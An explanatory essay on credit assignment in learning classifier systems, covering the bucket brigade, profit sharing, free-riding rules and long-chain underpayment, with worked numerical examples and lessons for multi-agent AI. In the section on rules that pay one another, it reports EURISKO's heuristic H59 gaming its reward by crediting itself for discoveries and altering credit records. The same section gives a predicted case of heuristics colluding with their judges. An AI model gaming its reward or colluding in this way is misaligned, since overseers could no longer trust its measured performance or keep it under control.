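# Credit assignment failures in learning classifier systems and their lessons for multi-agent AI

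## How classifier systems pay and breed their rules

A learning classifier system is a machine-learning program made up of many small if-then rules. The rules compete to act, and the program keeps a running score of each rule's usefulness. A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, then copies and recombines the rules with high scores and deletes those with low ones. John Holland of the University of Michigan set out the idea in 1976. He and Judith Reitman published the first working version, called Cognitive System Level 1 (CS-1), in 1978, and Holland's 1980 revision became the standard design for many years.

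Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, reports that researchers struggled to make the standard design behave as Holland had envisaged, despite numerous modifications, and that interest waned. Much of the difficulty lay in scoring the rules. Reward from the environment arrives only now and then, and a long string of rules may have acted since the last one, so the program has to work out which of them led to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. In chess, as Grefenstette (1988) points out in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, the decision just before checkmate is not usually the one that lost the game, and the hard part is finding the earlier one that did. Anyone who trains several AI agents on one joint score faces the same problem, and can study it in the old rule systems, which are small enough to work through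 by hand.

### Rules, messages and matching

A rule is written as two strings, a condition and an action, separated by a colon. A condition uses the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. In an action, # copies the digit at the same position in the matching message. Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, illustrate both uses with the rule 1#1:0#0, which turns 101 into 000. The same rule would turn 111 into 010.

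In a toy machine, messages are three digits long and the population includes that rule and three others. A condition's specificity is the fraction of its symbols that are not wildcards.

| Rule | Condition | Action | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 000 | 1 |
| B | 000 | 011 | 1 |
| C | 011 | 110 | 1 |
| D | 1#1 | 0#0 | 2/3 |

Suppose the machine's sensors read 101. The program puts this on the message list, a small shared workspace, and compares every rule with it. A and D match, so they form the match set and compete to act. If A wins, it posts 000 on the list for the next cycle, where B matches and posts 011. On the third cycle, C matches and posts 110, which makes the output hardware press a lever that brings a reward of 100. C triggered the lever press, but it had a message to match only because A and B had posted theirs first.

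The message list exists to make such chains possible. *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, a US patent by Holland and Burks, describes a simulated system that finds an object and moves up to it. When the object lies left of centre, one rule recodes the sensor message as internal message 4, which has no visible effect. A second rule matches 4 and posts message 8, which turns the line of sight 15 degrees to the left.

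### CS-1: credit for every rule since the last reward

CS-1 stored each rule's age, how often it had acted, and its predicted reward, which was the reward that using the rule typically brought. On each cycle, a heuristic picked the ten best matching rules based on specificity, predicted reward and other factors, and the program chose one of the ten at random. The program also kept an ordered record of every rule that had supplied an action since the last reward. When the next reward came, it adjusted the prediction of each rule in the record, making smaller adjustments for rules that had been used more often.

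According to the passage from Holland and Reitman that Bull quotes, a rule's prediction stayed the same or rose if it was no greater than the reward, and fell significantly if it was too high. Suppose rules A, B and C predicted 60, 100 and 150 before the lever gave a reward of 100. The predictions of A and B would stay the same or rise, and C's would fall. The prediction also served as the rule's fitness, which determines how likely the rule is to be copied, so overpredicting lowered that likelihood. A rule whose condition covers both high-reward and low-reward cases will overpredict in the low-reward ones, so CS-1 had some built-in protection against rules that were too broad.

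Holland and Reitman's CS-1 also allowed for the delay between a response and its reward. It reduced the reward credited to a rule, and the reduction grew each time a rule in the record had a lower prediction than its successor. Holland and Reitman found that this reduction closely tracked the delay. Bull sees this as an early form of temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions.

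CS-1 learned a simple maze with seven locations, two actions and two types of reward, and then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained copy did. The test was fairly easy because the system always started in the middle and had to keep going in one direction until it reached a goal, so two very general rules were enough. Needing so few rules helped CS-1, because its genetic algorithm tended to converge on one rule and had to run separately for each action.

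Grefenstette later studied a simplified version of this scheme under the name profit-sharing plan. An episode is a stretch of activity that ends in external reward. At its end, every rule that acted gives up a fraction b of its score and receives the same fraction of the reward:

new score = old score − b × old score + b × reward

With b at 0.1, a reward of 500 and an old score of 100, the new score is 100 − 10 + 50 = 140, which closes a tenth of the gap between the old score and the reward. In the toy machine, with a reward of 100 and scores that start at zero, the scores of A, B and C all rise to 10, then 19, then 27.1, and settle at 100, so the first rule in the chain learns as fast as the last.

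The weakness is in how an episode is defined. If the environment also gave a reward of 5 immediately after A acted, the episode would end there, and A would get no share of the 100 that came two steps later. For chess, Grefenstette suggests treating the whole game as one episode, which is sensible but requires someone to know in advance where the natural boundaries fall.

### The bucket brigade

Holland's 1980 revision did away with the record. In its place he put a chain of payments, the bucket brigade, named after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Each rule now carries a single number, its strength, and competes by offering a part of it:

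bid = β × specificity × strength

β is a constant between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1 and A and D both have a strength of 300, A bids 30 and D bids 20, because D's wildcard reduces its bid by a third. In the standard system, as Bull describes it, the program then draws winners with probabilities proportional to their bids, so A would win three times in five. Holland and Burks instead have the machine keep the highest bids, as many as the message list has room for.

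A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it. It gets its own money back, or fails to, when the next winners pay in their turn. The commercial language is only a way of describing bookkeeping: the program subtracts an amount from one stored number and adds it to another. For a rule that has acted,

new strength = old strength − own bid + bids received + external reward

This example leaves out D for now, so A, B and C act in order on every trial. All strengths start at zero, β is 0.1, and C, which pressed the lever, receives the reward of 100.

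| After trial | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 271 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 52.3 | 343.9 |

On the first trial no rule has any strength to bid, so C collects 100 and pays nothing. On the second, C pays 10 to B and collects another 100, leaving it with 190. On the third, B pays 1 to A and receives 19 from C, so B ends with 10 − 1 + 19 = 28 and C ends with 190 − 19 + 100 = 271. A receives its first income only on this third trial because credit moves back one link per trial.

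The strengths keep rising until each rule pays out as much as it receives. C bids 0.1 of its strength, so its bid equals the reward of 100 when its strength reaches 1,000. B then receives 100 on every trial, so its strength also settles at 1,000, and A's does the same. On each trial, C receives the reward of 100 and pays 100 to B, and B pays 100 to A. A also pays 100, but this payment leaves the population because the message A matched came from the sensors and not from another rule. The full reward has reached the first rule in the chain without any need to store more than one step of history.

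Grefenstette proves this for a chain of any length. His bids leave out specificity, so equal bids mean equal strengths, and he concludes that all the rules in a chain are equally strong at equilibrium. When the formula includes specificity, the bids are still equal but the strengths can differ. If D did A's job and received 100 each time, its strength would settle at 1,500, where its bid is 0.1 × 2/3 × 1,500 = 100. He also warns that real systems seldom reach equilibrium, because rewards vary and one rule may belong to several chains.

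Comparing the bucket brigade with profit sharing requires a change of scale, because Grefenstette credits only the fraction b of an external reward. On his scale, all three rules in the chain settle at 100 under either scheme. After three trials, however, all three are at 27.1 under profit sharing, while under the bucket brigade C is at 27.1, B at 2.8 and A at 0.1.

That is worth accepting mainly because every transaction is local. The program doesn't have to record past actions or decide where an episode begins, and many rules can act at once, whereas profit sharing assumes a single active chain. An early payment of 5 would do no harm here, because A would still receive B's bids afterwards. The drawback is that a rule's strength now estimates what the next rule will pay rather than the reward at the end of the chain. Grefenstette shows that the two can differ when a rule takes part in more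 than one chain.

In 1980 Holland also stopped penalising rules for predicting too much, as CS-1 had done. The bucket brigade instead credits early rules "if they (on average) make possible later, overtly rewarding acts" (Holland, quoted in Bull), but a rule that does well on average can still do badly in half its cases. With hindsight, Bull considers this change perhaps the most significant difference between the two systems. In 1995 Stewart Wilson returned to scoring rules by the accuracy of their predictions.

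Accounts of the bucket brigade also differ on which rules receive the bids and the external reward. Suppose a fifth rule, E, with the condition 101 and the action 100, wins a place on the message list alongside A, but no rule matches the message it posts. B then matches A's message and bids 10. In Holland and Burks's version, the program stores with every message the rule that produced it, and B's whole bid goes to A. In Bull's account, the bid goes into a common bucket that all the winners of the previous step share equally, so A and E get 5 each. For the external reward, the patent adds it to the strength of every rule active when the system reaches its goal. Bull finds that a 1985 paper by Holland includes all the rules that posted messages and that a 1986 one leaves them out.

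### Breeding the rules

The bucket brigade ranks existing rules but cannot create new ones. The genetic algorithm creates them, running from time to time and using strength as fitness. In the usual form, as Bull and Kovacs describe it, the program randomly selects two parents, and a rule's chance of selection is its strength divided by the total strength of the population. The program copies the parents, alters the copies, and uses them to replace two existing rules. These are also chosen at random, with the weakest rules most likely to be replaced.

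Crossover and mutation alter the copies. Crossover cuts both copies at the same random point and swaps the tails. If the parents are A (101:000) and D (1#1:0#0) and the cut falls after the second digit, the offspring are 101:0#0 and 1#1:000. On the input 101, the first behaves as A does. The second is new because it also responds to 111 with 000, so a second kind of situation now leads down the chain to the lever. This is an improvement only if pulling the lever earns a reward in that situation too, which the genetic algorithm cannot determine and which only later bids and payments will show. Mutation changes single symbols at a low rate, perhaps one in a hundred, so 1#1:0#0 might become 1#1:0#1.

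Strength now determines both which rules act and which rules breed, and the toy machine shows how this can cause problems. After three trials the strengths of A, B and C are 1, 28 and 271. If the genetic algorithm ran then, it would choose C as a parent about 90 per cent of the time and A about once in 300 draws. If it chose a rule to delete in proportion to the reciprocal of strength, it would choose A 96 per cent of the time. Yet the chain needs A as much as it needs C. At equilibrium the three would have equal chances, so a careful designer lets the strengths settle before breeding from them, and Holland and Burks specify that the population of rules should change much more gradually than the messages. Even then, breeding by strength is biased. D does the same work as A with a broader condition, but its strength of 1,500 would make it 1.5 times as likely as A to become a parent.

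### Single rules or whole rule sets

Stephen Smith, at the University of Pittsburgh, avoided much of this by breeding complete lists of rules. His 1980 system, LS-1, gives each list one score for how well it performs as a whole. Researchers call this the Pittsburgh style. Holland's approach, in which each member of the population is a single rule, is the Michigan style.

A Pittsburgh system does not need to divide the 100 among A, B and C. The list (A, B, C) scores 100, the list (A, B, D) scores nothing, and the genetic algorithm uses only these totals. Crossover swaps rules between lists, so groups of rules that appear in successful lists spread through the population without being scored themselves. But the method learns little from each trial. Every list has to run through a batch of tasks before it has a score, and the score does not show which rules helped, so an idle rule in a good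 list gets copied along with the rest.

Grefenstette compared the two styles on a grid of 288 states arranged in nine rows. A program made eight decisions to get from the top row to the bottom, and it received a reward, between 0 and 1,000, only at the end. The highest possible average reward was 1,000.

| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 250 |
| Single rules, bucket brigade | 468 |
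| Single rules, profit sharing | 632 |
| Whole lists, matching rules chosen at random | 724 |
| Whole lists, rules chosen by profit-sharing strength | 791 |
| RUDI | 943 |

RUDI, Grefenstette's hybrid, bred whole lists of rules. It used profit-sharing strength to decide which rule acted, and bucket-brigade strength only to sort the rules within a list before crossover. Bucket-brigade strength had been the worst guide to action, but it turned out to be a good guide to which rules belonged together. Rules that act in sequence drift towards equal strength under the bucket brigade, so sorting puts them side by side, and crossover then tends to keep them together.

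The table makes the Pittsburgh style look somewhat better than it is. The list-based systems held 50 lists of 64 rules each, while the single-rule systems could hold at most 128 rules, and the list-based systems' final scores come from the best list in the last generation. Each result is an average over five runs, and Grefenstette calls the single-rule figures inconclusive because they depend on settings that nobody yet had much experience tuning. The results are still fair evidence that credit for individual rules and credit for groups provide different information, and that a system can use both.

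In a Michigan system, the same rules must cooperate to earn reward and compete for a place in the population. The designer therefore has to reward rules for contributing, so that a rule's strength reflects what the population would lose without it, and also keep many different rules alive. Bull and Kovacs stress that the genetic algorithm searches for several types of rule that solve the task together, rather than the single fittest rule sought in ordinary optimisation. These goals conflict. The more strictly copying depends on reward, the sooner the most rewarded rule crowds out the rest, and most ways of protecting the others weaken the link between a rule's contribution and its reward. In the toy machine, C has earned the most reward after three trials. If copies of C filled the population, no rule would match the next time the sensors reported 101.

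## Rules that collect payment without contributing

The bucket brigade pays a rule for having been active just before another rule acted. The program never checks whether the later rule would have acted anyway, because that would require rerunning the same situation with the earlier rule switched off. A rule can therefore gain strength through good timing alone. A rule that collects payment without affecting the outcome is called a free-riding rule, or by some writers a parasite.

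How easily a rule can collect payment without contributing depends on whether the program splits each bid equally among the previous winners, as Bull describes, or pays it only to the rules whose messages were matched, as in Holland and Burks's patent. A criticism of "the bucket brigade" may therefore apply to only one version. Bull's comparison of Holland's 1985 and 1986 papers covers only the external reward, so it doesn't settle which version Holland used.

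### An equal split among the previous winners

Idle rules collect payment by filling spare places on the message list. In the cycle Bull describes in *Learning Classifier Systems*, the program first picks one matching rule to supply the external action, then lets other rules bid for the remaining places. These extra rules also count as winners, and each receives the same share of the next bids as the rule that supplied the action.

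In the toy machine, rule A matches 101 and posts the message that B matches. Suppose we add an idle rule P, which also matches 101 but posts a message that no rule matches. The message list has room for both, so A and P act together on every trial and split B's steady bid of 100, getting 50 each. With β at 0.1 and no wildcards in either condition, each rule bids a tenth of its strength. Each therefore settles at a strength of 500, where its bid equals its income, whereas A would settle at 1,000 without P.

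Suppose A has already reached 1,000 when P joins it with no strength at all.

| Trials since P joined | A | P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 739 | 261 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 561 | 439 | 1,000 |
| Equilibrium | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The total doesn't move, because the two rules together bid 100 and receive 100 on every trial. If another rule had acted before them, it would collect 100 from the pair, exactly as it would from A alone. The same holds for a larger crowd. With nine idle rules, each of the ten gets 10 and settles at 100, and together they still pass back 10 × 10 = 100. In general, with k idle rules beside it,

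strength of A = payment ÷ (β × (k + 1))

So the idle rules don't weaken earlier rules in the chain, but they do distort breeding and deletion. Suppose rule K, in another chain, has a strength of 1,000 and no idle companions. Before P arrived, A and K were equally likely to become parents. With one idle companion, A is half as likely as K, and with nine it is a tenth as likely. With nine, a program that deletes rules in proportion to the reciprocal of strength is also ten times as likely to delete A as K. The nine idle rules have a combined strength of 900, so the program picks one of them as a parent nine times for every time it picks A.

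If it does delete A, and no copy exists, B has nothing to match and the payments stop. The idle rules then lose a tenth of their strength each time they act and eventually die out too, but by then the population has already lost the chain.

A's bid has also dropped from 100 to 10, so a useless rule that matches 101 and bids 30 can take A's place on a crowded list. Bull reports that David Goldberg's gas pipeline controller of 1983, the first real-world application of Holland's design, had 60 rules and a message list with five places, and that it became an effective controller after about 1,000 simulated days. On a list that short, A can share the list with at most four other rules, so its strength can't fall below 200. But a short list also limits how many useful rules can act at once.

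An idle rule can even become stronger than the rule it accompanies, because wildcards lower its bid. If P's condition were 1##, it would bid only a thirtieth of its strength, and an income of 50 would raise its strength to 1,500, three times A's. But 1## also matches 100, 110 and 111. If those inputs are as common as 101 and no payment follows them, P receives 50 on only one activation in four, and its strength settles at about 375. Under the equal split, a rule can free-ride whatever its action, as long as its condition coincides with payment often enough.

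A rule can collect reward even when its action is harmful. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes the result as a tragedy of the commons. Many of Holland's rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so no rule clearly owns it, and any rule can profit from being active at the right time even if it makes the system perform worse. Suppose all the rules active at the goal share the external reward equally, and a rule H acts alongside C in a way that lowers the reward from 100 to 80. H collects 40 per trial and its strength settles at 400, while C's strength drops from 1,000 to 400. The population earns 20 less per trial than it did without H. H would still receive income if it lowered the reward further, as long as there was some left to share.

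### Payment for a matched message

Justin Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the other variant as a market in messages. A rule buys an input message at auction and then offers its own output message for sale. The environment sells the messages that describe the outside world and buys the outputs that the designer wants to reward. A rule that starts a round with strength w keeps w if it loses the auction. If it buys for B and sells for R, it ends with w − B + R. If it buys and then fails to sell, it ends with w − B.

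P never sells its message, so it loses a tenth of its strength each time it acts, falling from 500 to 239 in seven trials. A receives the whole 100 again and climbs back towards 1,000. Smith shows that for the usual kind of rule, the bid settles at the average return, which is the chance of a sale times the price. If some rule matched P's message one time in ten and paid 100 for it, P's bid would settle at 10 and its strength at 100.

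A free rider now needs another rule to match its message and pay for it, and broad conditions make this possible. Suppose P posts 100 and B's condition is #00 instead of 000. B matches both A's message and P's, although A's alone would have activated it. If the program divides B's bid between the two suppliers, P returns to 500. The more wildcards the population's conditions contain, the less protection the matching requirement gives.

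Duplicate rules are a harder case, because each can be a free rider by the definition above even though the population needs one of them. Rule D (1#1:0#0) posts the same message as A on input 101, so either can activate B. If they share B's bid, A settles at 500 and D, with its lower bid, at 750. On this input, the program could remove either rule with no effect, but if it removed both, nothing would press the lever.

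Matching messages also does not determine which rules should get the external reward. On one reading of the patent, every rule active at the goal gets the full 100. An idle rule Q that matches B's message alongside C then settles at 1,000, like C. B now receives 100 from each, so its strength rises to 2,000, and its bid of 200 raises A to 2,000 as well. Q has doubled the strength of every rule upstream of it, although the lever still earns 100. In their own artificial economy, Baum and Durdanovic found that programs evolved to exploit any such way of creating money without solving the problems they were given.

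### What strength leaves out

A rule's strength measures the payment it collects. In the examples so far, strength has had little relation to how much the population would lose without the rule.

| Case | Rule | Strength | Reward lost per trial without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | A | 1,000 | 100 |
| A and P, equal split | A | 500 | 100 |
| A and P, equal split | P | 500 | 0 |
| A and nine idle rules, equal split | A | 100 | 100 |
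| A and D, same message | A | 500 | 0 |
| A and D, same message | D | 750 | 0 |
| C and H, shared reward | C | 400 | 80 |
| C and H, shared reward | H | 400 | −20 |

Later work on teams of learning agents calls the values in the last column difference rewards. A genetic algorithm that selects parent rules by strength uses the previous column, where A and P have the same value.

Hayashi and Suematsu, in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs*, call this the "rule strength vs rule set performance problem". They argue that keeping only the strong rules does not necessarily give the best rule set, because a strong rule may depend on weak ones for its income. Among nine idle rules, A is one of these weak rules, with a strength of 100 while B and C hold 1,000 each. A breeder that kept only the strongest rules would discard A and cut off the income of B and C.

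They list free riding among the reasons researchers had become disappointed with classifier systems, along with the questions of how to define strength and whether to use the bucket brigade or profit sharing. They cite a 1989 critical review by Stewart Wilson and Goldberg and a 1997 paper by T. H. Westerdale, "Classifier systems – no wonder they don't work". Baum and Durdanovic cite the 1989 review for the harsher verdict that classifier systems had never succeeded in chaining rules together dynamically to solve interesting problems. Smith points to it as a starting point on two weaknesses, long chains of rules and pairs of rules in which a specific one should overrule a general one. Free riding was thus part of a wider complaint that Holland's rules did not learn to cooperate.

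Westerdale's analysis, as Hayashi and Suematsu report it, shows that the bucket brigade fails when the current input doesn't reveal which state the world is in. (Such worlds are modeled as partially observable Markov decision processes, the POMDPs of their title.) This can produce unearned payment even when only one rule acts at a time. Suppose rule G acts in two equally common situations that produce the same input, and its action earns 100 in one and nothing in the other. G has a single strength, so its bid settles at around 50 in both. Rule X always leads to the good situation and rule Y always leads to the bad one, but each receives 50 and its strength settles at about 500. Y's payment comes from the reward that X made possible. Profit sharing, which credits every rule in an episode with the final reward, would credit X with 100 and Y with nothing.

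Hayashi and Suematsu point out that wildcards have the same effect as poor sensors, since a rule with a # in its condition treats different inputs as one even when the sensors report everything. The same wildcards let a small set of rules cover many cases.

Westerdale's answer was profit sharing over an infinite time span, but he did not show how to calculate it. Hayashi and Suematsu estimate it by sampling. Each time a condition occurs, their program subtracts the long-run average reward from each reward that follows and adds up the results, giving later ones less weight. It then averages these sums over all occurrences. The estimate converges slowly, which they accept in order to get the credit right.

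However, it would not separate A from P. Two rules that always act together are always followed by the same rewards, so a method that assigns credit based only on what happens afterwards must credit them equally. Telling them apart requires trials in which one acts without the other.

Westerdale also objected to using one number for both a rule's payoff and its availability, meaning how readily the program should use it. If one rule has twice the expected payoff of another, the program should always choose it. Under Holland's lottery, if two rules bid 100 and 50 and earn what they bid, the program picks the better one only two times in three and earns 83 on average instead of 100. Free riding makes this worse, because when P halves A's strength, A also loses more contests with rival rules, even though it is still as useful to B.

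### Rules that pay one another

Rules can also pay each other in a loop. Suppose rules L and M each have a strength of 500, and each one's message triggers the other. L acts and pays M 50. M, now at 550, acts and pays L 55. L then has 505 and M has 495, so the total is still 1,000. The pair can continue indefinitely without earning anything. Together they have as much weight in breeding as A did at its strongest, and they take up a place on the message list at every step.

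When the program pays only for matched messages, such a loop can persist on its initial strength but can't grow. One member of the loop is always among the previous winners, so the equal split gives the loop a share of whatever the next winners bid. Part of the loop's own bids goes to other rules, but the loop no longer depends on lucky timing.

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) argue that unproductive loops go broke if rules can't create money and must pay for the computation they use, because a group can then gain money only from outside. The plain bucket brigade meets only the first condition, since it conserves the bids that pass between L and M but charges nothing for computation. A charge of 1 per cent of the pair's total strength at each step would halve that strength in 69 steps.

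Their argument was about EURISKO, which was not a classifier system. Douglas Lenat's program searched for new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, by working through agendas of tasks. It gave each heuristic a number called Worth, and had no bids or bucket brigade. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. He and his colleagues at first could not see what made it so good. They then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. P's case is milder because P only collects what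 the payment scheme assigns to it. H59 altered the record that EURISKO used to work out credit, which a classifier rule cannot do by posting messages.

Miller and Drexler doubted that Lenat's repair went far enough. They argued that it works only if every part of the program that assigns value is on the protected level, which would prevent a large part of the system from evolving. They also expected a ban on self-reward to lead to collusion between heuristics. A heuristic that regularly gets high ratings from a particular judging heuristic would benefit from passing some of its reward back, which would increase the favourable judge's influence. They presented this as a prediction, not an observed result.

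### Remedies and what they miss

A tax is the easiest remedy to add. The program can tax every rule a little on every trial, or tax a rule whenever it bids. Neither tax helps A against P. With a tax of 1 per cent of strength per trial, both rules pay out 11 per cent of their strength and take in 50, so both settle at about 455. A tax on bidding has the same result, because P bids whenever A does.

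A tax does remove rules with no income, such as the closed loop or, under a tax on living, a rule that never matches. But it also weakens useful rules that the system seldom needs. A rule that acts once in 100 trials, and receives 100 each time, would reach a strength of 1,000 without the tax. With a 1 per cent tax on living, its strength swings between about 149 just after it acts and 55 just before it acts again, which makes it a likely candidate for deletion. The tax also reduces the amount that A and P together pass back along the chain, from 100 to 91. Baum and Durdanovic found that their economy collapsed into a collection of essentially random programs when money leaked out of it too fast.

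Wilson's tax was narrower. In his systems BOOLE (1987) and ZCS (1994), it applies only to matching rules that proposed an action other than the one the program took. Bull says the purpose is to make the system use its fitter rules more. ZCS also has no message list. It groups the matching rules by action, and those that propose the chosen action, called the action set, pay and receive payment together. P could not earn payment from an irrelevant message in ZCS, because a rule has to propose the action that the program takes. However, a redundant rule that proposes the same action as a good one still gets an equal share, and it isn't taxed because it is in the action set.

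Payment by matched message deals with P directly, but it fails to pay rules that contribute by changing the outside world. Suppose rule F turns a camera, the sensors report what is now in view, and rule J matches that report and bids 100. F gets nothing because J's message came from the environment. F also loses a tenth of its strength every time it acts, so its strength dwindles toward zero even though the whole sequence depends on it. An equal split would pay F in full, since it depends only on which rules were active on the previous step. A designer choosing between the two must either overpay bystanders or leave some real contributors unpaid. ZCS doesn't offer this choice. It has no message list, so one rule can set up another only through the environment, and payment has to be based on timing.

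The Pittsburgh style avoids the division. Hayashi and Suematsu built a hybrid called GLS that breeds whole lists of rules by the average reward each list earns, so no rule is copied because of its own income. GLS also keeps values for individual conditions and actions, but uses them only to improve the choice of actions within a list. Only the most specific matching rule is active at any moment, so P could not act alongside A.

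The drawback of GLS is the amount of computing it needs. On a 16-state test world of Grefenstette's, it found that four rules were enough for the best possible performance. It kept ten lists and evaluated each for 10,000 steps, and the solution that Hayashi and Suematsu print comes from the 40th generation. Even if each list was evaluated only once per generation, that comes to four million steps.

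Like other Pittsburgh systems, GLS copies a good list's idle rules along with its useful ones. In a harder test, each sensor message had 16 digits, which allows about 43 million different conditions, but only 92 messages ever occurred. When Hayashi and Suematsu first ran GLS on it, the ordinary rules rarely matched and a catch-all default rule made most of the decisions. They then lengthened the lists to 100 rules and used more wildcards. This made matches more likely, but the longer lists left plenty of room for idle rules. In the 16-state world, a list could hold at most four rules, so an idle rule took the place of one the system needed and lowered the list's score. Such a tight limit works only if the designer already knows roughly how many rules the task requires.

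## Early rules in long chains that go underpaid

The bucket brigade can also give a necessary rule too little credit, even when no free-riding rule shares that credit. A rule near the start of a long chain may wait dozens of trials before it receives a noticeable amount. Until then, a genetic algorithm that selects parents by strength treats it as one of the worst rules in the population.

### How slowly credit travels

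Credit moves back one rule per trial, as in the three-rule example, because a rule can pass back only what it collected on earlier trials. A rule k places before the rewarded one therefore receives nothing until trial k + 1, and the first amounts it receives are tiny because each rule bids only a tenth of its strength.

If all strengths start at zero and β is 0.1, the strength of the rule k steps before the last one, as a fraction of its final value, equals the chance of getting at least k + 1 heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten, where n is the number of trials. Rules earlier in the chain therefore take longer to gain strength. Profit sharing credits every rule used since the last reward, so all the rules gain strength together.

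| Trials | Last rule | Fifth from last | Tenth from last | Any rule, profit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.2% | almost 0 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 57% | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 55% | 100% |

If the genetic algorithm runs after 50 trials and deletes rules with probability inversely proportional to their strength, the tenth rule from the end of the chain is about 40 times as likely to be deleted as the last one. If the deleted rule has no copy, the rules before it lose their source of strength and gradually weaken.

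Breeding can also disturb a chain that has already settled. Suppose every rule holds 1,000 and the program replaces one in the middle with an identical rule that starts at zero. The new rule has little to bid at first, so the rule before it sinks to about 613 after ten trials. The rule before that sinks to about 715 after twenty, and the dip keeps moving back along the chain. If the program breeds every few trials, its early rules may never receive a steady income.

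The 1989 review by Wilson and Goldberg, quoted in Cliff and Ross's *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (1995), reports that early rules tend to stay weaker than later ones however often the sequence repeats. One reason is that the right rule may not always come next. If each rule is followed by the right successor only nine times in ten, the tenth rule from the end settles at 39 per cent of the last rule's strength. The other reason is that many sequences may lead into the same final rules, which are therefore rewarded more often.

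### Grefenstette's comparison

The two schemes differ in more than speed. Grefenstette compared them in a small world of ten states, with the genetic algorithm switched off. Each episode began in one of two states, chosen at random, and took three moves. From one start, rules R1, R3 and R6 led to a reward of 1,000. From the other, R2 acted and the program then chose between R4 and R5. R5 led through R7 to a reward of 300. R4 led to a state where R6 also acted but earned no reward. He likened the situation to an endgame in Othello, where the same move can win from one position and lose from another.

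After 1,000 episodes the strengths were as follows.

| Rule | Profit sharing | Bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1,000 | 648 |
| R3 | 1,000 | 645 |
| R6 | 999 | 531 |
| R2 | 299 | 567 |
| R4 | 4 | 644 |
| R5 | 300 | 300 |
| R7 | 300 | 300 |

Under the bucket brigade, R6's strength reflected both its wins and its losses. R1 and R3 always led to a reward of 1,000, but their strengths were about a third lower than that. R4 led to no reward, yet it ended with more than twice the strength of R5, so the lottery picks R4 68 per cent of the time. The program averaged 526 per episode, out of a possible 650.

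Profit sharing averaged 628. It drove R4's strength almost to zero. R6 then seldom acted in the losing state, and its strength rose to 999. Grefenstette takes this as support for Westerdale's description of the bucket brigade as a scheme that rewards subgoals. Under the bucket brigade, R4 gets credit for reaching a state where a usually successful rule can act, whether or not that rule succeeds there.

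The same weakness probably contributed to the bucket brigade's poor score on his 288-state grid. The rewards of 1,000 lay in two narrow bands of the bottom row. A program starting in the top left corner had to move right on at least seven of its eight steps to reach one of these bands, so it could hardly recover from an early mistake. Both tests suited profit sharing, however, because reward came only at the end and no episode could stop early with a smaller reward.

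Grefenstette kept bucket-brigade strength in RUDI for grouping rules. If the losing state in the small world had had a payoff of 300, R6's strength under profit sharing would have settled somewhere between 300 and 1,000, while R1 and R3 stayed at 1,000. Those strengths would not show that the three rules form a chain, but their similar bucket-brigade strengths would.

### Discounted payment in ZCS

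Under the plain bucket brigade, every rule on a route to reward settles at the same bid, however long the route. Wilson noticed the drawback in ANIMAT, a 1985 system that steered a simulated creature towards food. As Bull recounts, nothing in its payments favoured the shorter path, so Wilson had each rule estimate its distance from the food and divided its strength by that. ZCS replaced the estimate with a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each payment as it moves back. If S is the total strength of the current action set,

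new S = S + β × (reward + γ × next S − S)

In the version Cliff and Ross tested, "next S" is the strength of the strongest set of rules available on the next step, whether or not the program chooses it. They kept Wilson's settings, with β at 0.2, γ at 0.71 and a reward of 1,000 for food.

At equilibrium, the action set that reaches the food has a total strength of 1,000. The set before it has 0.71 × 1,000 = 710, and a set k steps before the rewarded one has 1,000 × 0.71^k.

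| Steps before the rewarded move | Total strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 710 |
| 5 | 180 |
| 10 | 33 |
| 11 | 23 |
| 13 | 12 |

The discount makes ZCS favor short routes, but it also keeps the strength of early rules permanently low. A genetic algorithm that compares rules by strength can therefore rate an early rule as nearly worthless relative to rules that apply next to the food, even when the early rule is correct, necessary and fully trained.

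### Memory, and collapse in a corridor

ZCS has no message list, so it reacts only to what it senses at the moment. Cliff and Ross added a remedy that Wilson had proposed, a small register of bits that rules can read and set. Setting a bit is purely an early contribution, since it brings no reward until a later rule reads the bit and makes the right move.

Their creature moved through a grid of trees and could sense only the eight cells around it. In one maze, two cells looked identical but called for opposite moves. With one bit of memory, the rules learned a nearly optimal path. Without memory, they learned to choose between the two moves almost at random, which was slower but far better than wandering. Two bits were enough for a harder maze with four identical-looking cells, each requiring a different move. With one bit, the rules learned roundabout routes that left the bit in the right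 state before the creature reached a confusing cell.

The method would be hard to extend because each added bit triples the number of possible actions. A rule can set the bit to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. Eight bits give 59,049 combinations of move and memory change, and a starting population of 400 rules can contain at most 0.68 per cent of them.

A more immediate problem was that performance sometimes fell almost to its level before learning. Cliff and Ross suspected that the memory was the cause, so they built a simpler test, a corridor through the trees with food at one end. Every cell looked different, and in each cell only one move led closer to the food. To their surprise, ZCS without memory failed there too. Adding memory made the results significantly worse.

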